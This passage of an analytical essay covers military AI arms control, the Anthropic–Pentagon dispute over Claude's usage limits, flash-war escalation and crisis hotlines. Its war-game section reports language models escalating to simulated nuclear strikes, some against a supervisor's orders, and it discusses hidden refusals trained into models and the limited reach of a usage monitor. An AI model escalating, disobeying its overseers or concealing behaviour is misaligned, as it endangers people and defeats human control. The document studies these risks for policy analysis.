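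The lack of verification does not explain the difference, because the Geneva text has none either. It also does not explain why the United States supported the UN resolution in 2024 and opposed it in 2025. The software was no harder to inspect in 2025, but a new administration hostile to international rules on AI had taken office. The resolution mostly arranged a meeting, and even a perfect inspection method would not have won the new administration's vote.

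Verification probably matters more once the talks begin. The Geneva negotiators at least have a weapon to define, but nobody has explained how a rival would detect a breach of the binding ban on AI in targeting that some delegates proposed in June.

### Whether the promises change anything

Supporters of voluntary commitments expect them to become habits and later law. The Dutch government says its UN resolution lays the basis for international norms. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for arms control on AI and point to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War as an alternative. The Missile Technology Control Regime shows that an informal arrangement can restrain states for decades.

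Missile exports are far easier to see than software, however, and a rival cannot respond to a breach it never notices. A country that makes a promise about its internal software therefore has to uphold it through its own training, legal reviews and officers who refuse to cut corners.

The United States wrote the Political Declaration, which promises care and senior oversight. Three years later its forces bombed the school in Minab, after the Pentagon had cut most of the staff who check for risks to civilians. One attack under a different administration does not prove that the declaration had no effect, but it shows how easily a new government can set such a promise aside.

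France and Germany signed the A Coruña principles and also supported moving towards negotiations on autonomous weapons. Critics still suspect that voluntary rules take the place of stricter ones, since a government can point to its principles when asked for a treaty. In several sessions at the Seoul summit, participants were urged to move on from the debate about autonomous weapons. But the United States, which opposes binding rules in Geneva, has abandoned the voluntary ones too, and a government that wanted them as an excuse to avoid a treaty would have kept them.

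Dividing the subject between Geneva and the wider UN talks may do more harm. Since 2024, delegates in Geneva have been able to leave targeting software to the wider talks, which have no mandate to negotiate anything. Even without those talks, though, states seem very unlikely to have agreed on a binding limit for such software.

The nuclear promise could become more precise without any inspection. Under the 2025 resolution, nuclear-armed states would publish how people keep control of their command systems. The United States and China could each announce which steps in the table on missile alerts a person must carry out, and with what independent evidence, without sharing any code. Neither could check the other's announcement, but each would know what the other had promised about warning and advice.

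## Anthropic's usage limits and the Pentagon

Governments make all of these promises about their own conduct, but a company that supplies the software can also set limits in its contract, without a treaty or consensus among states. Its staff may also work on military networks that no rival's inspector could access. The clearest test of such limits is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, over two conditions on the use of Claude.

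### From contract talks to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these conditions as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

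That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into all its AI service contracts.

Another dispute began at about the same time. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that an Anthropic executive had asked one of the Pentagon's software suppliers about the use of Claude in an overseas operation, and had questioned that use. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

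On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Amodei refused in public and pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

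On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it. The war on Iran began the next day, and Claude was reportedly still running inside Maven. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft contract.

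### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in California and Washington because Hegseth had relied on two laws. One concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, concerns the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" an information technology product.

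Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in the California case on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it in public, and that the first law did not allow Hegseth to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. She cited the government's own conduct as evidence against it, including Michael's email and later discussions with Anthropic about using Mythos, a new model, in sensitive work. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

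On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task. He wrote that Anthropic acts "with noble intentions", according to RedState, but he considered the company's motive irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that under the majority's reading a contractor must "Agree to the Secretary’s demands or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

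The rulings can both stand, because only the California law requires something like hostile intent. But the courts disagree about the Pentagon's motive. The appeals court thought the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, since the company had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment. That refusal explains why the Pentagon would want another supplier, but not why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from every company that does business with the military. Lin's account is more convincing on that point.

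Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work for it.

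### What a supplier can see and stop

A supplier can enforce a limit by training the model to refuse, filtering requests, or holding the customer to a contract. Anthropic uses all three for its commercial customers. The military used a separate version, Claude Gov, and Lin describes the two disputed limits on that version as "purely contractual".

Once Anthropic had handed the model over to the Pentagon or one of its contractors, the company could not see the military's prompts, change the model or switch it off. A monitor on Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the monitor could not block anything. Anthropic also could not secretly change the model through an update, because each update requires training a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud provider test before approving.

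| How the military gets the model | What the supplier can see | What the supplier can stop |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary commercial service** | Requests that its safeguards flag | It can block a request or close the account |
| **Cloud service on a classified network, with the supplier's filters** | Whatever its filters and cleared staff may examine | It can block requests that the filters recognise |
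| **Model handed over, like Claude Gov** | Nothing directly | It can train refusals into the model beforehand, or withhold the next model |
| **Downloaded open weights** | Nothing | Nothing, because the user can train the refusals away |

Subcontracting further separates the supplier from the military user. The military reached Claude Gov through other companies' platforms, and it was those companies that agreed to the usage policy. Anthropic would therefore depend on a partner to report a breach, and the partner's staff work under secrecy rules. Without such a report, Anthropic can do little except ask. Its executive apparently did ask about the overseas operation, and Michael cited the question as a reason to call the company a threat.

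Trained refusals work even when the supplier cannot see how a model is being used. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic helped fix the problem. But a refusal has to be based on something in the request. If a program sends Claude a picture and asks which vehicle is a missile launcher, the request does not show whether an officer will read the answer or a drone will act on it. Training can probably stop a model from helping to design a chemical weapon much more reliably than it can prevent the model's use in an autonomous weapon.

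### The case for the limits and the case against

Anthropic gave a technical reason for its limit on fully autonomous weapons and a political reason for its other limit. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive called today's most advanced AI "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Amodei supported the partly autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine and thought that fully autonomous ones might become critical to national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on their reliability, but the Pentagon did not accept. On this reasoning, the limit would lapse once the models and the safeguards around them were good enough.

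The objection to mass surveillance does not depend on how well the models work. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. Amodei argued that AI could assemble these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life, on a huge scale, and that the law had not caught up. A promise to use AI only lawfully gives little protection against surveillance that is still legal.

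The government first argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to a limit. If that is accurate, the proposal was unworkable for anyone facing an incoming missile. But the government later abandoned the claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

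The argument from training is much better. A company that objects to a use could build a refusal into its next model, and the military might discover it only in combat. MeriTalk reported that Katsas accepted the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage". Thayer (2026) made a related point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court. Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objected to a supplier of essential AI reserving control over lawful military uses. Hegseth likewise said that the president and the American people should decide such matters, "not unelected tech executives".

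The argument's weakness is that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not remove the risk. A supplier could sign "all lawful uses" and still train a hidden refusal into its model. The government's lawyers told the California court that they feared this whatever the contract allowed, which left distrust of Anthropic in particular as the remaining objection. Lin took their statement as a concession that signing would not have saved Anthropic.

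The government's position suggests that arms control for military AI would be hard to verify. Its lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, Huamani (2026) reported in Fortune. The appeals court also accepted that the Pentagon could make a "clean break" with Claude to avoid the delay and expense of reviewing its uses system by system, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The lawyers had reason to exaggerate because they were defending a ban, and the Pentagon did test each Claude model before using it. But a rival's inspector would have to both evaluate the models and review their uses, with less access and less time than the Pentagon had.

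### The terms other suppliers accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists much the same two limits as Anthropic's and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract lets the Pentagon use the AI for "all lawful purposes". It bars the Pentagon from using the AI to independently direct autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon writes that policy, and its directive on autonomous weapons sets conditions for them but does not ban them.

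OpenAI answers that the contract refers to today's laws and policies, so later changes would not loosen it. The published wording only partly supports this, because it gives a date for the directive on testing weapons but not for the policy on human control. The protection against surveillance is firmer, since an amendment of 2 March rules out deliberately tracking Americans, including with data bought from companies. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would also need a new agreement.

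OpenAI relies more on technical control than on wording. It provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own filters, and has security-cleared engineers working with the government, which gives it a much better chance of noticing a breach than Anthropic had. OpenAI also claims that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because that would require installing them on the weapon itself. This claim is too strong, because a cloud model could direct a missile battery or a warship with a reliable connection, and the weapon would still meet the Geneva definition. Jamming makes this much less practical for a drone.

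A supplier with such controls is also more exposed to the law the Pentagon used against Anthropic. National Law Review warns that, under the appeals court's reading, the government could designate a software company just because it can push updates or cut off a customer who does not pay. OpenAI updates filters that can block military requests, which looks more like manipulation than anything Anthropic could do to Claude Gov. The Pentagon accepted this from OpenAI, which had agreed to its wording, but the ruling would make it easy for the Pentagon to reverse that decision.

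By 1 May the Pentagon had agreements to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The tools are for "lawful operational use". The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* presumes that the other seven companies accepted the same usage terms as OpenAI, but outsiders cannot confirm this. A July letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) complained that the Pentagon had not told Congress or the public how it uses these tools.

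### Models that need no supplier

The list of eight includes Nvidia, which publishes the weights of many of its models, and Reflection, a start-up that set out to build open-weight models. Once a military has downloaded the weights, the publisher may still hold it to a licence, but can't close its account or update a filter. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B is available to download, so the Pentagon could run it without OpenAI's filters or staff. It would be weaker than OpenAI's best model, but perhaps good enough to sort reports or label intercepted messages.

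A supplier therefore has most influence when its model is clearly better than anything the customer could download or buy elsewhere. Anthropic had some of that advantage in February, when Hegseth threatened to compel it to supply Claude. He also told the company that he had many other vendors to choose from, and he signed them up within about two months of the designation. If all the leading companies had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to choose between accepting them and using weaker models. OpenAI asked the government to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company, but those terms already conceded use for "all lawful purposes".

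Even a limit that every American company upheld would be a poor substitute for an agreement between rivals. It would bind only American forces, and China could not verify their compliance, so a Chinese commander would have no more reason to show restraint. Google's departure from Project Maven in 2018 did not stop the targeting system, and Google is now one of the eight suppliers.

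## How automated forces could escalate a crisis

An encounter between the automated forces of two countries could start a war that neither government wanted, and a supplier's contract terms have no effect on such an encounter. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists "flash wars" among the risks that analysts have attributed to military AI.

### Two swarms that cannot wait

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) explain how automated forces might escalate a crisis. They start from crisis instability, a Cold War term for a situation in which each side gains by striking first, so fear alone can start a war. Missiles with several warheads made this worse, because one missile could destroy several enemy missiles on the ground.

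Altmann and Sauer expect a similar problem if two countries deploy swarms of autonomous drones close to each other during a political crisis. Each swarm's software has a split second to decide whether the other swarm has begun to attack. If the software waits for more evidence and the attack is real, the whole swarm may be lost. A glint of sunlight can look like a rocket's flame, and a malfunction or a sudden turn can look like an attack. Neither side can test its software against the other's in advance, and Altmann and Sauer think nobody could foresee every way the two might interact.

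A simple calculation shows why even well-designed software might fire at a false alarm. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, L the extra loss from answering a real attack too late, and C the cost of starting a fight by mistake. Firing has the lower expected cost when

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose L is the harm from holding fire during a real attack and C is the harm from firing on a false alarm. If L and C are equal, the software should fire once an attack is more likely than not. If L is nine times C, it should fire at anything above 10%, and about nine in ten alarms at that level would be false. The threshold therefore depends on who sets C. A naval officer who counts only the drones at risk will set C much lower than a president who counts the war that might follow. If each side suspects that the other has set a low threshold, it has more reason to believe its own alarms.

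Once one side has fired, the exchange can grow quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that one drone launches a missile by mistake, and that every two seconds one side answers the other's last action with 1.2 times as much force. After 25 steps, or 50 seconds, the response is about 95 times as large as the first launch (1.2²⁵ ≈ 95), and the two sides together have fired about 570 missiles. The designers need not have planned this growth, because two programs that are designed to respond in equal measure would produce it if each overcounted incoming missiles by 20%.

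If each response is only 0.9 times the last, the exchange shrinks to about 7% of its original size in the same 50 seconds. The fighting therefore grows only if the multiplier is above 1, however fast the responses come. Speed matters because people need time to stop the exchange. If an officer spent two minutes on each response, the same 25 steps would take 50 minutes, which might be enough for someone to notice that the first missile was a mistake.

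Real swarms would run out of missiles, and a cautious commander would limit what the software may fire without permission. Either side could set such a limit alone, but its rival could not see it and might not believe in it. Sharing the software would let the rival test against it, but would also show the rival how to trick or overwhelm the swarm. A minimum distance between swarms would be easier to check because it is visible from outside.

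Altmann and Sauer considered an agreement among the leading military powers to limit encounters between swarms and to exclude targets such as nuclear weapons, but they thought states would reject it because they would lose too much military capability. Promises to obey humanitarian law would not help either, because two swarms could start a war by destroying each other over an empty sea without harming any civilians.

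Swarms may also make a deliberate attack more tempting. They put no pilots at risk, can be cheap, and are hard to stop when they arrive from many directions at once. Small drones could damage the antennas and sensors that nuclear forces rely on, and underwater drones could help track nuclear-armed submarines. A government that feared this might consider using its nuclear weapons early. However, Altmann and Sauer do not expect the same escalation when only one side has autonomous weapons.

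They had no military example of two autonomous forces escalating, so they took their examples from commerce. In April 2011 the pricing programs of two Amazon sellers reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. The price climbed for weeks before one of the sellers stepped in, and nobody bought the book at that price.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented parallel is the "flash crash" on the American stock market. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the federal agencies that regulate futures and shares. It concentrates on the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The table lists the events in order, in New York time.

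| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| **2:32 p.m.** | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| **2:41 to 2:44** | The price falls by about 3% |
| **The seconds before 2:45:28** | High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, trade 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| **2:45:28** | The exchange's computers stop trading for five seconds |
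| **2:45:33** | Trading resumes, and prices stabilise and then rise |
| **2:51** | The fund's program stops selling, by now in a rising market |

Traders were already nervous that day because of bad economic news from Europe. The fund had set its program to sell at 9% of recent trading volume, without regard to price or time. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) explains that the program's first sales increased trading volume, which made it sell faster. High-frequency traders then passed the same contracts back and forth, which added to the volume although few people actually wanted to buy. The program sold its first 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale by the same fund had taken more than five hours to reach that number.

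By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion. Mother Jones (2010) quotes the official finding that the fund and other sellers of its kind sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while buyers took only about 50,000.

The software appears to have worked as its designers intended. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's trading records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded as they had on the three previous days. Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, a statement by a commissioner at one of the regulators, also concluded that "there was no one culprit". Altmann and Sauer fear the same problem with swarms, where each side's software could pass its own tests and the danger would appear only when the two sides' software interacted.

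The five-second pause was automatic too, since no person could have reacted in time. According to IFM (2011), an account from a futures industry institute, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange executed none of them. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), credits the pause with giving buyers time to return.

The pause covered only the E-Mini. A separate shortage of buyers hit individual shares at about the same time, and some trades went through at prices as low as a penny. An official advisory committee later said that five seconds had worked well on the day but might be too short if real news were driving prices down, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. In a war, the equivalent would be a pause during a real attack.

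The comparison with war fails mainly because the exchange controlled every trade and could stop all the programs at once, so nobody lost anything by waiting. Two hostile forces have no shared authority that can stop them both, and the one that pauses first may lose its weapons while the other continues. Missile strikes also can't be undone, while exchanges could cancel trades made at clearly mistaken prices.

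A pause of a few seconds was enough for the market to turn because low prices attract buyers. Heavy military losses may instead make each side more determined to retaliate. The crash shows that automated systems can get out of control within minutes and that a very short pause can stop them if everyone has to obey it, but not that two armed forces could arrange such a pause between themselves.

### War games with people and language models

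Researchers cannot stage a real crisis between automated forces, so they use war games. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, RAND, 2020) describes one in which human players commanded crewed and autonomous forces and could choose how much autonomy to give their systems. Some used the settings to signal resolve, much as a government might move troops towards a border. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to escalation that the players had not intended.

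This sequence is plausible because the setting that makes a threat convincing also removes the time to reconsider it. But it comes from one exploratory game, and different players might have used the settings more cautiously. The team also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate, but this is a judgement about future systems that the game did not measure.

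Later studies used AI models as the players. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of one language model play eight invented countries over 14 simulated days. Each day the countries could choose among 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict. They did not tell the models that the world was simulated.

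All five models that Rivera and colleagues tested escalated in some form, often suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict. The models tended to build up their arms and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz point out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. All five models are now obsolete, and Rivera and colleagues warned that the prompts' wording probably affected the results.

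The concern remains with newer models. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study of 12 models, including OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5, in which some launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Models that reasoned longer were no safer. The choice of model matters, though. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) cites other tests in which a small Llama model escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

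*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the most detailed study of how such a crisis unfolds. In 21 games totaling 329 turns, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. In each turn, both players chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and they could announce one action and take another. To imitate accidents, the simulation sometimes raised a nuclear-level action by one to three steps. Only the player whose action had changed knew that it was an accident.

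At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, while GPT-5.2 reached it twice because an accident raised a lesser strike or threat to the maximum. In one of those turns GPT-5.2 had described its planned strikes as "strictly limited". Of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes that Payne could follow up, only a quarter led the opponent to de-escalate.

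The effect of deadlines on GPT-5.2 is the most useful result for anyone who has to approve such a model for military use. The model used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, and its share of wins rose from zero to 75%. A tester who had seen only the games without deadlines would have judged it very cautious, perhaps too cautious.

The rules explain some of the violence. A player that escalated further than its opponent gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, but conceding would usually have moved it closer to defeat. The deadlines were also part of particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario. They limited the number of turns, and no model had to answer within seconds. The games show how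 models behave when they expect to lose, a situation similar to the swarm's incentive not to wait, but they do not test machine speed.

Twenty-one games is also a small sample, and Payne acknowledges that it cannot give firm statistics for every finding. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026) covers a wider range of choices, including the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control as well as escalation. Larger tests will make models easier to compare, but they will not solve the problem of realism.

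A simulation can show that a model is capable of a certain behaviour and that a change in the situation makes that behaviour more likely, but it cannot give the probability of a real war. The invented countries have no real cities to lose, and a real leader would have advisers and allies and would be much more afraid. An article in War on the Rocks argues that researchers need to calibrate AI players before their games can provide more than anecdotes. Payne cites a 2024 study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. This suggests that the scenario alone does not explain the models' behaviour, though both groups were playing a game.

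The language-model games also concern a different use of AI from the one Altmann and Sauer describe. A swarm would probably run on specialised control software, whereas a language model is more likely to advise officers at a headquarters, as Claude could through Maven, and those officers could still reject an aggressive plan.

Nobody can verify that a model will not choose a catastrophic escalation. States could still agree to keep such models away from weapon controls, and inspectors could try to check this with methods like those Mittelsteadt proposes for drones. Fujimoto and Benz therefore go too far when they conclude from the verification problem that no arms control agreement could realistically be enforced if armed forces deployed such models today.

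### Secure forces and extra time

Automation may not make crises more dangerous. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) sets out both sides of the argument. Horowitz, a senior Pentagon official until 2024 and a co-author of the West Point study on automation bias, argues that the danger depends mainly on second-strike forces, the nuclear weapons that would survive an enemy's first attack and could be used to retaliate. The more confident a government is in these forces, the less reason it has to take risks with AI.

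The calculation for the swarms shows why. If a country's missiles are on submarines that the enemy cannot find, responding late does it little extra harm. When L is only a ninth of C, the threshold for firing rises to 90%, and the government can wait to see whether the alarm is real. Two navies could apply the same idea to drones by each keeping a large reserve far from the other side, so that losing the forward swarm would not decide the battle.

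This is less reassuring about countries with weaker forces. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be more tempted by automation. Russia, which considers its conventional forces inferior, has shown interest in Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone whose status is disputed. Autocrats who distrust their officers might also prefer software that cannot disobey. The countries with the most reason to use AI dangerously may therefore be the least willing to accept limits on it.

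AI could also weaken second-strike forces by helping an enemy find them. Drones might follow mobile missile launchers, and networks of sensors might detect submarines. Horowitz doubts this will work well soon. An attacker would have to track every launcher across a large country and hit them all before they moved. Watching the oceans would take a great many sensors, along with better batteries and communications. But in a crisis, a government acts on whether it believes its forces are safe, and a rival's boasts about its AI could undermine that belief even if the technology does not work.

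Horowitz also expects armed forces to be cautious, because they want weapons that work and leaders dislike giving up control of a war. Competition could weaken this caution. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said that the United States would let machines decide to kill only where events moved faster than people could react. Altmann and Sauer quote him as admitting that a rival "more willing to delegate authority to machines" might force the United States to reconsider.

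Automation might even give people more time to decide. Ballistic missiles take about 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, and confirming that the launch is real takes up much of that time. If a missile would land in ten minutes and analysts need four to confirm the warning, the president has six minutes to decide. If software cut the confirmation to one minute, the president would have nine, with more time to call an adviser or wait for a second radar.

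The gain depends on the software being accurate. No country has a large set of real nuclear attacks to train it on, so developers would have to use simulated ones. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a malfunction. An officer who trusted the system more might have passed the alarm on. Horowitz expects overconfidence in a technology to be most dangerous when it is new, before users have learned its limits. After some failures they may trust it too little and ignore it when it could expose a false alarm.

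Horowitz admits that there is not yet enough evidence to settle the matter. A RAND study for the US Air Force gives some support to the calmer view, finding that a single technology rarely causes deterrence to fail. But according to the study, the risk is greatest when several technologies combine to worsen older causes of war, which may well happen within two decades. This could happen, for example, in a fast conventional war, where leaders who fear losing within hours may allow commanders to launch nuclear weapons without further orders, or decide to launch on a warning alone.

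The argument about extra time applies much better to nuclear missiles than to swarms, because two swarms a few kilometres apart may have only seconds to react, too little for faster detection to save minutes. CNAS (2021) warned that if combat moves too fast for people to follow, they may lose control over how far it escalates and find it much harder to end. The machines would then have to carry out any pause themselves, as the stock exchange's computers did, and the two sides would have to agree on it before the crisis began.

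## Proposals for communication between opposing forces at machine speed

The crisis links that rival states use today depend on people to write and answer messages. According to Altmann, a supersonic missile takes 7 to 20 seconds to cross 10 kilometres, so two drone swarms at that distance could exchange fire before anyone reached a telephone. Researchers have proposed faster links, but the proposals are vaguer the less they rely on people.

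### Hotlines and unanswered calls

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent messages to Moscow by commercial telegraph. The ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled praying that the messenger would not "stop to chat on the way with some girl" (Ruhl 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*). In 1963 the two governments set up a direct link between Moscow and Washington, which used teleprinters instead of telephones. Both governments used the link during the Six-Day War of 1967 and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

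The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea between the United States and the Soviet Union forbids warships to aim their weapons at the other side's ships in mock attacks and requires them to signal dangerous manoeuvres with an agreed code. A captain can obey these rules without calling anyone, so the agreement does not need a fast connection between capitals. In 2013 the United States and Russia added a voice line for serious computer incidents and a way to send written warnings through the centres that already exchanged notices of missile launches.

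The United States and China have had a hotline between their capitals since 1998 and a defence telephone line since 2008. A call on the defence line needs 48 hours' notice, according to Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a preview of research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. That is more than 8,000 times the flight time of the slowest missile in Altmann's example.

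Crisis communication can also fail because one side does not take the call. American calls went unanswered after the US bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China refused the Pentagon's request for a call between the two defence chiefs. Beijing had already stopped using the defence line in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which summarises a South China Morning Post report, calls this a suspension. Karson and Koh say that China never formally suspended the line but cancelled so many related talks that it became useless.

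The line has reportedly worked at least once. In 2020 American officials learned that Chinese commanders feared a surprise attack, and General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, reassured his counterpart.

Other rivals have left working hotlines unused. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan. India reportedly did not use the hotline between the two countries, and it admitted the mistake two days later. Nobody died, and Pakistan did not retaliate.

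### A channel for AI incidents

Karson and Koh propose a US-Chinese channel for events in which an AI system malfunctions, or is misused or hacked, and lives or property are in immediate danger. Participation would be voluntary. The State Department could run the American side with the government's AI testing centre, and the foreign ministry could run the Chinese side with the internet regulator. Officials would exchange routine messages to keep the channel in use.

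They prefer civilian agencies because governments tend to cut military contacts first when relations worsen, and they would leave clearly hostile acts by states to other channels. Both choices make the channel more likely to survive a dispute, but they also make it poorly suited to an encounter between armed drones. A naval officer would have to explain the event to a diplomat, who would relay the explanation to another diplomat. The country under fire also would not know whether the event was a malfunction and therefore belonged in the channel.

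Ruhl proposes a hotline that would also cover military systems, either as a new line or through an agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing ones. In Ruhl's example, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants to tell the Chinese that whatever the drone is doing is unintended. The hotline could help if the drone drifted towards a Chinese ship for an hour, but not if it fired.

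Hotlines also come first on the list in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), which drew on a workshop held by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley. The paper favours such measures because states can start small and build up to formal rules. It notes that states can also discard them more easily than formal rules. China has done this with telephone lines whenever it was angry.

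### Rules for vehicles, and a network for leaders

Horowitz and Scharre have proposed an international agreement on autonomous incidents, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would give uncrewed vehicles rules of behaviour that the other side can observe. Ruhl reports that the US National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created, also suggested such an agreement, and that a Chinese senior colonel, Zhou Bo, has praised the 1972 agreement as a model for managing the rivalry between the US and China.

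This would remove much of the need for messages. If both sides knew that an uncrewed boat would never point its fire-control radar at another vessel, a boat that did so would be either faulty or hostile. The 1972 rules also apply to a ship whoever or whatever is steering it, so nobody would have to prove that a vehicle was autonomous, a difficulty that has troubled attempts to inspect drones. But the rules cannot show whether a boat that breaks them is faulty or hostile, and an uncrewed boat has no captain aboard to explain by radio, as a captain could in 1972.

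CATALINK, a proposal from the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, would give leaders of several nuclear-armed states a simple device for exchanging short text messages, on a network designed to keep working after cyberattacks or nuclear explosions had knocked out ordinary communications. Existing hotlines are less robust. In 1965 a Finnish farmer cut the Moscow-Washington cable with a plough. CATALINK is for stopping a war that has already begun. Leaders would still have to read each message, think and reply, which would be far too slow for an encounter between two swarms.

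### Letting the machines talk

In 2020, Altmann argued in a single sentence of the Toda brief that better communication could help to prevent crisis instability, "but this would have to be at machine speed". The brief does not include a design for such communication.

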